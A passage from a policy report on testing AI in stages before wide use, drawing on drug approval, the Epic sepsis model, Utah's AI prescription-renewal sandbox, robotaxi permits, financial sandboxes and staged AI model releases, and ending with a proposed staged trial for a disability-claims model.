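The models also assume that someone acts on bad news. Koh and Sanguanmoo ask whether a regulator would later want to abandon its own rule, and show that, under certain conditions, their cap is the only policy with their worst-case guarantee that the regulator would keep. But their regulator always wants what is best for society. Guerreiro and colleagues mention that companies may capture regulators, but do not model this. None of the models includes an official who hides a bad result to protect a programme, as happened with Robodebt.

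The extension of Gans's model can include this problem. If a planner acts on a discovered harm only with probability $r$, the chance of finding the harm and stopping it is $qr$, which replaces $q$ in the formula. An agency with an 80% chance of detecting a harm but only a 25% chance of acting on it has the same threshold, 0.27, as one that always acts but detects a harm only 20% of the time. An excellent control group would do little to justify early use in such an agency unless someone else could stop the tool.

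## How does medicine test in stages before wide use?

Drug regulation lets someone other than the developer stop a product. In the United States, a company cannot sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, usually after several rounds of trials, each larger than the last. The rules for clinical software are looser. Hundreds of hospitals were already using one prediction tool when a large outside test found that it missed most cases of the condition it was meant to predict.

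### How a drug reaches patients

A company first tests a drug on cells and animals to look for toxic effects and choose a starting dose. It then sends the FDA the results and a plan for testing the drug on people. The trial can begin if the FDA does not object within 30 days and an ethics committee approves it. The table gives the typical trial size at each stage. The Phase 1 figure comes from the trade site PharmaNewsIntel, and the Phase 3 figure comes from a textbook, RAPS's *Fundamentals of Pharmaceutical and Biologics Regulations*.

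| Stage | People | Main question |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20–80, mostly healthy | What dose can people tolerate? |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Does the drug seem to work, and at what dose? |
| Phase 3 | 300–3,000 patients | Do patients do better with it than without it, and what harm does it do? |
| Phase 4, after approval | Several thousand or more | What rare or slow harms appear in ordinary use? |

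The numbers grow as the uncertainty shrinks, so most participants join only after smaller groups have faced the greatest risks.

Drugs move from one phase to the next without having to meet a general pass mark. The company decides whether the results justify the cost of a larger trial, and the FDA can halt any trial it considers too dangerous. Companies can ask for advice on designing Phase 3, but under FDA guidance they don't have to follow it. The strictest test comes at the end, when the FDA decides whether well-controlled trials have shown that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The company has to choose the main outcome of such a trial before it starts.

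Most drugs that enter clinical trials are never approved. BIO, the biotechnology industry's trade group, tracked thousands of drug programmes from 2011 to 2020. About 52% of the drugs in Phase 1 advanced, as did 29% of those in Phase 2 and 58% of those in Phase 3, and the FDA approved 91% of the applications that followed. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of 7.9%. MedShadow, a patient information site that cites the FDA, gives a much lower rate of 25–30% for Phase 3. According to TrialSearch's *What Are the Phases of Clinical Trials?*, drugs commonly fail in Phase 2 because they work less well than expected, are too toxic or have too small a market. The whole process typically takes 10 to 15 years, according to the health company PatientsLikeMe.

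The failures are a strong argument for testing. Every drug that entered Phase 3 had already looked promising to experts who had studied it for years, yet about four in ten still failed there, according to BIO. An agency that expands an AI tool after an encouraging pilot is relying on the kind of early evidence that often misleads drug companies.

Even Phase 3 trials are too small to find rare harms. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has a 26% chance of including even one such death. Harms that resemble common illnesses can be even harder to spot. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a long trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Heart attacks are common, so a doctor whose patient had one could not tell whether Vioxx was the cause.

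### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

In 1957 the German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative, and pregnant women also took it for morning sickness. About 10,000 babies were born with severe defects, often with shortened or missing limbs, before West German sales ended in late 1961.

Thalidomide never went on sale in the United States. A 1938 law already required evidence of safety, although a drug could go on sale automatically if the FDA didn't object in time. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, kept asking for more data. But the American company seeking approval had already given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 doctors for what it called investigational use. Many of those doctors kept no record of which patients had taken them.

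Congress responded to thalidomide in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. Companies now had to prove that a drug was both safe and effective, and could not sell it until the FDA actively approved it. The law also tightened control of trials, including rules on consent. Thalidomide's problem was safety, so requiring proof of effectiveness was not an obvious response. The trial rules addressed the disaster more directly, because the company had distributed the drug widely under the name of research. The US exemption for AI pilots could similarly allow an AI system to be used widely under the name of a pilot.

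### The cost of delay

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the new law had done more harm than good. He used trends from before 1962 to predict how many new drugs companies would otherwise have introduced, and found that the actual number had fallen by more than half. He also checked whether the law had kept useless drugs off the market. He reasoned that if it had, doctors before 1962 should have tried many new drugs and then given them up, but he found little sign of this in sales figures. He estimated that the law's net cost to patients was equal to a 5–10% tax on the drugs they bought.

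One reply is that sales are a poor measure of whether a drug works, because many patients recover anyway and their doctors credit the drug. When the FDA reviewed 3,443 products approved between 1938 and 1962, it found 1,051 of them ineffective. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas also reported in 1978 that the productivity of drug research had fallen in Britain too, though by less than in the United States. Peltzman had assumed that the law explained all of the American decline, but it probably explains only part of it.

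Some of the delay came from queues at the FDA rather than from the trials. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, and typical review times roughly halved over the following decade. The change sped up approval without reducing the evidence required.

Another change in 1992 did lower the evidence needed at first. Under accelerated approval, a company can sell a drug for a serious illness based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. It then has to run a confirmatory trial to test whether patients live longer or feel better. The route began as a response to AIDS, when patients would have died waiting for final proof. It also gave patients early access to the leukaemia drug Gleevec, which turned out to be extremely effective.

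Later trials sometimes fail to confirm the benefit a drug was approved for. The FDA approved Makena in 2011 to prevent premature births. A confirmatory trial found no such benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval more than five years earlier. Only 20 had been shown to improve survival or quality of life. Companies had withdrawn ten, and seven were still unresolved.

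The closest precedent in drug regulation for using AI first and studying it afterwards is accelerated approval, which allows a drug to be sold before a trial has confirmed its benefit. Once the drug is on sale, its maker has less reason to hurry the confirmatory trial, and patients have less reason to join one where they might get a placebo. In late 2022 Congress gave the FDA power to require that the trial be under way before approval. A similar rule would require a benefits agency to choose its control group before it starts using an AI summariser.

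### The Epic sepsis model

The medical-records company Epic included a model for predicting sepsis in its software, and hundreds of hospitals switched it on without needing FDA approval. The sepsis model is a narrow tool, but hospitals could easily adopt a general-purpose model the same way.

Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 7% of them. Given one randomly chosen stay with sepsis and one without, the model gave the higher score to the one with sepsis 63% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and Epic had reported between 76% and 83%.

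At the alert level the hospital used, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases. It still raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis. An alert would be most useful when clinicians had not promptly treated sepsis with antibiotics, but the model flagged just 183 such stays.

Jercich notes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he thought too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. This is a good reason for someone other than the developer to choose the outcome used to judge a tool. Hospitals want to know whether an alert comes in time to help, which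 they can't learn from billing codes.

In 2024 Kamran and colleagues found that the model's 87% ranking accuracy over whole hospital stays fell to 62% when they used only data from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 53% when they used only data from before doctors had ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have been partly detecting that doctors already suspected sepsis.

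The tool's accuracy also differed from hospital to hospital. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study in which the tool did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. One good external test would therefore not have been enough to show that it worked well elsewhere. By the time of that study, more than half of US hospitals used the tool.

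### How the FDA handles clinical AI

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat patients, but a 2016 law exempts some software whose recommendations a clinician can check independently. The agency has authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, most for reading medical images. Nearly all went through a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The maker often does this by testing the device on stored images, without a trial of whether patients do better. Such tests may be enough for software that measures a heart on a scan, but they are much weaker evidence for a tool whose value depends on how doctors respond to it.

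Normally, a significant change to a device requires a new application. Since 2022, US law has allowed makers to get some changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the maker describes what it intends to change, how it will retrain and test the software, and what performance the new version must reach, and assesses the risks. For example, a maker could retrain a sepsis alert each year on data from new patients, provided the alert still caught at least a stated share of cases in a fixed test. A change outside the plan still needs another review.

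This would suit an agency that wants to keep its summariser up to date. But the agency would need to know what might change, and a company that builds on someone else's general-purpose model usually does not know how the next version will differ.

Generative AI remains largely outside this system. A chatbot that its developer doesn't market for medical purposes generally doesn't count as a medical device, even if many people ask it about their symptoms. The FDA had not authorised any generative AI devices for mental health when its advisers met to discuss the subject in November 2025. In January 2026, the agency relaxed its guidance on decision support so that more software can give a clinician a single recommendation without device review.

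### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Utah has been trying staged review with a generative AI product. A state office can suspend a rule for one company for up to 12 months while it supervises the results, which is called a regulatory sandbox. In October 2025 the office signed an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI went live in mid-December, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). The system can renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression (*Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, 2026).

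A patient proves their identity and photographs an old prescription label or pill bottle. The patient then answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in health, and the software either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. The software cannot prescribe a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the original rule for reducing doctors' involvement. For the first 250 patients, a doctor would review each prescription renewal before it went to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors would review every decision afterwards. After that, they would check 5–10% of renewals each month. The agreement listed measures, including how often doctors agreed with the AI, but set no score the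 AI had to reach.

With 192 drugs and 250 patients, doctors might have stopped reviewing a drug's renewals in advance without ever having seen one. The state has since fixed this. Each group of medicines now moves to the next stage separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the state's approval, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In January, Fortune (2026) had reported a rule of 250 per category, based on the company's account. The new rule is much better, but 250 cases is still a small sample. If doctors found no dangerous mistakes in 250 renewals, the true rate could be as high as about one in 80, at 95% confidence.

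In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board called for the trial's immediate suspension, and the board complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce argued that the trial was safe because a doctor still approved every renewal. That answered the immediate worry, but not the objection to later renewals without a doctor's review at the time. The American College of Physicians opposes such renewals, pointing out that a request for more pills may be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

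Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the pilot's first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case, and at least one of the two supported renewal in 97% of cases. Doctors thought 31% of the AI's decisions not to renew were too cautious.

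*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical board, reports that doctors agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This is encouraging, but the doctors worked for Doctronic and relied on information the AI had collected. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, the doctors might miss it too and approve the same renewal. The state has started an independent review. Doctronic also said it could tune the system to approve more renewals. That may help patients, but the agreement rates would then describe an earlier version of the system.

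About three months in, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found possible vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse. The office had no robust evidence of benefits, because it planned to measure most of them in later phases. This reverses the order for drugs, whose makers must show a benefit before wide sale. Measuring benefits later is easier to defend when the AI is renewing drugs that doctors have already prescribed. But without a comparison with patients who renew in the usual way, nobody will know whether the AI keeps more people on their medicine.

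Later agreements are stricter. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, to reach more than 98% agreement over the first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000. Doctronic's first results would not have met these thresholds, although its list of drugs is much broader. In trials where AI can begin a treatment, a severe adverse event automatically returns every case to human review.

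After about seven months, Doctronic was still in its first phase. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that in October 2026 Utah approved three more health trials that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. Utah can waive only its own rules. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal law technically doesn't allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

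### What carries over to general-purpose AI

A trial can be judged independently even if the developer runs it. Drug companies run and pay for most trials of their own drugs, but FDA reviewers can reanalyse the data on individual patients. A benefits agency could likewise test its own AI summariser if an outside body received the case records and could check the analysis.

The practice of naming the main outcome in advance also applies to AI testing, and it can greatly change results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) looked at large, publicly funded American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when researchers rarely had to register their main outcome publicly, 17 found a benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Other things changed too, but the earlier researchers' freedom to choose what to report probably explains part of the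 difference.

Regulators' power to refuse approval matters most when results are unclear, because a drug stays off the market if its trials don't show that it works. Governments could adopt the same rule for high-stakes uses of AI without copying medicine's ten-year timetable, since many effects of an AI summariser would appear within months.

Other parts of the system depend on a pill containing the same molecule every year. A vendor can replace an AI model overnight, so an agency would have to repeat some tests for each new version.

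Regulators also approve a drug for particular uses. Doctors can prescribe it for others, and in one study about a fifth of US prescriptions for common drugs were for unapproved uses. A general-purpose chatbot may not have been approved for any particular use.

Finally, a drug mostly affects the person who takes it, so a trial can compare patients who took it with patients who didn't. Antibiotics are an exception, because they can cure every patient in a trial while their widespread use breeds resistant bacteria that harm people who never took them. Health services therefore track resistance across whole populations and hold some antibiotics in reserve. An AI summariser that had passed its trials would need similar monitoring, to detect whether examiners were losing their skills or its summaries had the same omission in every office.

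## How are driverless cars, financial products and AI models released in stages?

Driverless cars, financial products and some AI models are released to the public in stages, as drugs are. The schemes differ in what they test, what must happen before access widens, who can stop the release, and how problems were handled. Driverless cars have produced by far the best evidence about safety, most of it after companies began carrying passengers. Staged releases of AI models have mostly focused on misuse and dangerous capabilities, so they provide little evidence about how the models affect claimants, patients or pupils.

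### California's permits for driverless cars

A company that wants to run driverless taxis in California needs permission from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether its cars can drive themselves on public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company can carry passengers in them and charge fares, as CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* explains.

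| DMV permit | Safety driver | Passengers, with the commission's permission |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | Required | Free rides only |
| Driverless testing | None | Free rides only |
| Deployment | Not required if the car can drive without one | Paid rides |

The DMV tightened its own rules in April 2026. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must drive 50,000 miles, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, at each testing stage before it can move on. It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe. The commission's requirements did not change, according to the law firm Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy duty deployment* (2026).

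California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the deployment rules, requires applicants to submit a year of data on collisions, hard braking and stranded vehicles. They must also define the roads and conditions their cars can handle, and certify that the cars cannot drive themselves outside those limits. To widen the limits later, a company must update its safety case and generally test for another 25,000 miles, whereas a general-purpose chatbot has no such limits.

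The 50,000-mile requirement can expose a car that drives badly, but is too short to show that a car is safer than a person. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest American robotaxi service, estimates that human drivers on comparable streets have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, an average human driver would have about an 83% chance of completing 50,000 miles without an injury crash. Crashes that cause serious injuries are rarer, at 0.21 per million miles. A car would need to drive about 14 million miles without one to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was below the human rate.

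### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

In August 2023 the utilities commission allowed Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. Less than eight weeks later, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi ran over her and stopped. It failed to detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

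The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video, but technical problems stopped the relevant part from playing. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*), Cruise gave NHTSA the video the same day. But Cruise left the dragging out of its written report, which had to describe events after the impact, and did not correct this in a later report. In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence the investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

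The California DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits on 24 October 2023, 22 days after the crash. The main grounds given in its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) were that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. According to Smart Cities Dive, the department said Cruise had at first withheld the part of the video showing the dragging. Cruise said at the time that it had shown the full video. A law firm that later investigated for the company blamed connection problems and a decision to show the video without explaining it.

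The suspension sent Cruise back to an earlier stage instead of shutting it down, since the company could still test with a safety driver. Separate permits made this easy. But the DMV relied on Cruise for the facts, and for three weeks the company kept operating driverless cars that might have done the same thing again. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The video made the omission hard to maintain. But the 2026 rules require a recorder that stores sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. That minimum would not have captured the dragging, which came after the collision, although robotaxis usually record much more. A benefits agency has no comparable record unless it keeps each summary, the file it was based on and the examiner's decision.

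### Waymo's crash record

US companies must report crashes involving automated driving systems to NHTSA. This makes road safety unusually easy to study, because researchers can count these crashes and compare them with those of human drivers in the same cities.

The strongest independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compares about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same places. Waymo had 68% fewer crashes that people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

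Waymo reports that by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. They had about 182 injury crashes, and Waymo estimates that average human drivers would have had about 1,023 over the same distance. Waymo published its method in a journal paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles.

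Insurance claims provide another check, since they depend less on how a company describes a crash. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by researchers at Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re that covered 25.3 million miles.

| Evidence | Who produced it | Driverless miles | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
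| Police-reportable crashes | Insurers' institute | About 50 million | Human drivers, same places and years | 68% fewer |
| Injury crashes | Waymo | 271.3 million | Estimated human rate on similar streets, excluding freeways | 82% fewer |
| Serious-injury crashes | Waymo | 271.3 million | As above | 95% fewer |
| Injury insurance claims | Waymo and Swiss Re | 25.3 million | Insured human drivers | 92% fewer |

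The results depend on some judgements. Waymo assumes that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, and raises the human crash rate to account for them. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The insurers' researchers had to decide which robotaxi crashes a reasonable person would have reported, and counted only 64 for Waymo's driverless cars. Their results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

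Waymo's injury figures also probably look somewhat better than they should because some of its cars crash with nobody inside. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify crash reports from all operators. In about half of the driverless crashes, the robotaxi was empty, so there was no passenger to injure. Among the more serious crashes in the study, 28% of those involving driverless cars caused an injury, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. The driverless figure rose to 44% when Jang counted only cars with people inside, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. They can't explain the lower rate of police-reportable crashes, since an empty car can still hit things.

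Waymo's cars are very probably safer than the average human driver on the streets where they operate. Three kinds of evidence agree, and one of the studies came from researchers outside the company. There is less evidence about deaths because they are rare, at just over one per 100 million miles driven in the US. The results do not apply to other companies. Operators have had to report their crashes to NHTSA but not their mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. The insurers' researchers identified 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise but could not calculate its crash rate. California's new rules require mileage data, which should help.

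This evidence strongly supports the argument that some things can be learned only from use, because no plausible amount of testing before the first paid ride would have produced it. But it also required a human comparison group and a law that made companies report failures.

### Safe on average, but barred from freeways

Regulators needed to know more than the crash statistics showed. In November 2025 Waymo began offering the public rides on freeways. A year later the DMV barred it from every freeway in California, calling its driving there an "imminent hazard to public safety". *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars had entered a closed construction area on Highway 101, and that another had tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo said nobody was hurt in the construction-zone incidents.

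California's freeway ban on Waymo covers both paid service and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo can still operate on city streets and plans to test on freeways with a specialist in the car. Before freeway service can return, the company must prove that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, although the order covered only California. This was the second halt to its freeway rides in the state in 2026, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

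Days later, Waymo filed two recalls, which for robotaxis mostly means software changes. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that the company was still developing a remedy for cars entering closed freeway lanes.

A software fix doesn't always work. Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025 because some had driven past stopped school buses that had their warning lights flashing. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the remedy was adequate, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had fully installed the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

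A driverless car can crash far less often than a human driver and still behave dangerously around a school bus. None of these buses was in a reported collision, so a crash rate would not have included the incidents. But police, school districts and passers-by could see them, and some filmed them. When an AI model leaves a nurse's note out of a disability file, passers-by have no way to see the omission.

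The regulators' response was fairly proportionate. They stopped the service on one kind of road and left the rest running, which is much easier to justify politically than an all-or-nothing decision. The 2026 rules also let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, speed or operation in bad weather.

### Britain's financial sandbox

A small financial firm may need authorisation to sell a new product, but it can't show how customers will use the product without selling it. To address this, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates Britain's financial firms, proposed a sandbox in 2015 and admitted the first companies in 2016.

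A firm applies to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) with a plan for a live test, usually lasting up to six months. The FCA checks that the product is genuinely new, could benefit consumers, and needs this kind of test. It can then grant a restricted authorisation that limits the number or type of customers. The firm and the FCA agree on what to measure and how to protect customers, both during the test and when it ends. The firm cannot sell more widely until the FCA lifts the restrictions.

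The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) describes safeguards that varied with the risk. Firms that transferred money through digital currencies had to guarantee the full amount. Firms testing automated financial advice had a qualified adviser check the software's recommendations. The adviser's check, like the specialists' check in the Home Office's asylum pilot, made the test safer but less informative.

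About 90% of firms in the first group that completed their tests went on towards a wider launch, compared with the 58% of drugs that get past Phase 3. The FCA may have chosen good firms, and firms with weak products may have dropped out before finishing. But a sandbox also seems to be a much less demanding test than a clinical trial, since a firm can complete it without proving that its product leaves customers better off than an existing one would.

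Regulatory sandboxes spread quickly. More than 50 regulators have adopted them, including the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, according to Guerreiro and colleagues, whose economic model favours limited release when a product's harms are uncertain.

The best-known evidence for the British scheme concerns investment. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli and colleagues, 2024) compared firms that entered the sandbox with similar firms that had not. Entry increased the capital a firm raised by about 15% and its probability of raising any by about half. The paper attributes this partly to investors being less uncertain about a firm that a regulator has examined. This benefits firms, especially young ones that investors find hard to judge, but it does not show that customers lost less money or bought more suitable products.

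The sandbox has clearly helped firms raise money, but evidence on consumer protection is much weaker, and it is uncertain whether the sandbox has made the wider market safer. The FCA's safeguards probably protected people during the tests, and the sandbox let the regulator see problems before a product had millions of users. A six-month test can reveal a missing payment, but not a pension that turns out to be inadequate 20 years later.

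### The AI Act's late sandboxes

The EU AI Act requires every member state to have at least one sandbox for AI systems. In August 2025, a year before the original deadline, only Spain had a sandbox running, and 16 countries had announced no plans for one, according to parliamentary research cited in Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026). Spain's sandbox had hosted 12 high-risk systems.

The EU has since moved the deadline to 2 August 2027, as SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* reports. It has also created an EU-level sandbox, run by the European Commission's AI Office, that gives smaller companies priority.

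In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo sees only a weak incentive for companies to join, because participants who act in good faith and follow the agreed plan avoid administrative fines but remain liable for any harm they cause. But the rule is good for the people affected, because a claimant who wrongly loses a benefit during a test is harmed as much as one who loses it afterwards.

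If a sandbox required a comparison group and published the results, it could produce the evidence that public agencies lack. But a company can use one mainly to find out how to comply with the law. A regulator may then approve a summariser's documentation and data handling without learning whether claimants do better or worse.

### GPT-2 and the limits of holding a model back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but withheld the full version because it worried that people would use the model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. OpenAI first released a small version with 124 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, then two larger ones in May and August. It released the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

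*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI and outside researchers studied misuse between the steps. Readers gave the full model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, hardly more than the 6.72 for the next largest version. Other researchers found that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output, and also examined bias in the text. It released the full version after finding no strong evidence that the smaller ones had been misused.

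Nobody outside OpenAI had to approve any of these steps, and OpenAI set no threshold in advance that would have kept the full model private. It also had limited control over the timetable. In August two researchers from Brown University released their own copy of the full-size model, trained with about $50,000 of computing. After that, withholding the original protected the public less.

Each step of GPT-2's release was also irreversible, because anyone could keep a copy of a model's parameters once OpenAI had published them. OpenAI could delay the next version but could not recall the last one, whereas California can take a robotaxi off the freeway overnight. The staged release gave researchers time to prepare and started a useful debate about how to publish such models, but it produced little evidence about effects on people because hardly any hospitals or schools were using language models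 then.

### Claude Mythos Preview and government testing

Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was much more restricted. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic did not offer it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to selected companies and other organisations that maintain important software, so they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Because the model stayed on servers that Anthropic or its partners controlled, Anthropic could withdraw access, which OpenAI could not do with GPT-2.

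Glasswing only partly fits the limited release in Guerreiro and colleagues' model, though they present it as an example. Anthropic could learn about the risks of Mythos from how its partners used it, but a major purpose was to give defenders a head start. Fixing a browser's flaws before a dangerous tool becomes common makes the eventual release safer, even if the developer learns nothing new about the tool. The partners were also experts with a strong interest in security, so their experience is weak evidence of what ordinary users would do.

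The US government then became more involved in releases. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But in the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

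The government can stop a release, but outsiders can't tell what result would lead it to do so. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, reported in August that many details of the process remained confidential. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into a power station would help attackers. The case for keeping the criteria and the appeals procedure secret seems weaker. When the DMV suspended Cruise, it published the legal grounds the same day.

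The government's main AI testing body, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has concentrated on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. These risks deserve priority before release because one person with a dangerous model could harm many others, and because a developer can study them without knowing which hospital or benefits agency will buy the model.

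But the results can't be used to judge a model that summarises disability claims, because how useful a model would be to a bioterrorist or hacker doesn't show how well it summarises. A model that is useless to both may still leave out the fact that a claimant cannot stand. Thirty days would also be too short to observe the effects on claimants, since someone who wrongly loses a benefit may wait much longer for an appeal.

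## How could general-purpose AI be evaluated in stages?

Suppose a benefits agency wants to go beyond summaries and use a general-purpose model that reads each disability claim and recommends allowing or denying it. An examiner still makes the decision. In this example, the agency has 1,280 offices with four examiners each, and every office decides 200 claims a quarter, or about a million a year across the agency. The examiners wrongly deny 1.0% of all the claims they decide. If the model raised that to 1.2%, about 2,000 more people a year would wrongly go without a benefit.

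The agency could test the model in five stages. The review board in the table consists of statisticians, doctors and representatives of claimants. A body outside the agency, such as the national audit office, appoints the board.

| Stage | Main outcome | Pass mark | Stopping rule | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 3,000 past claims | Wrongful denials the model would recommend | No more than examiners made on the same files, and no severe errors | One severe error means changes to the model and a new test on new files | The agency's evaluation unit |
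| 2. 8,000 live claims, output hidden from staff | The same, plus files the model cannot process | About as accurate as in Stage 1, with usable output for 99% of files | Stop if the error rate is double that in Stage 1 | Review board |
| 3. Six-month randomised trial in 40 offices | Wrongful denials per 100 claims decided | The 95% confidence interval excludes a rise of one percentage point | Pause at 30 wrongful denials in the first 2,000 assisted claims | Review board |
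| 4. Rollout to offices in random order | The same | Halfway through, the interval excludes a rise of 0.2 points | No more offices start if those with the model are doing significantly worse | Head of the agency, if the board certifies the pass |
| 5. Monitoring, with 2% of claims decided without the model | The same, plus examiners' accuracy without the model | As in Stage 4, every year | Suspend the model if the board confirms a rise | Review board, and permission lapses unless renewed |

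### How many claims a trial needs

Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give a standard formula for comparing two groups of equal size:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.842)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

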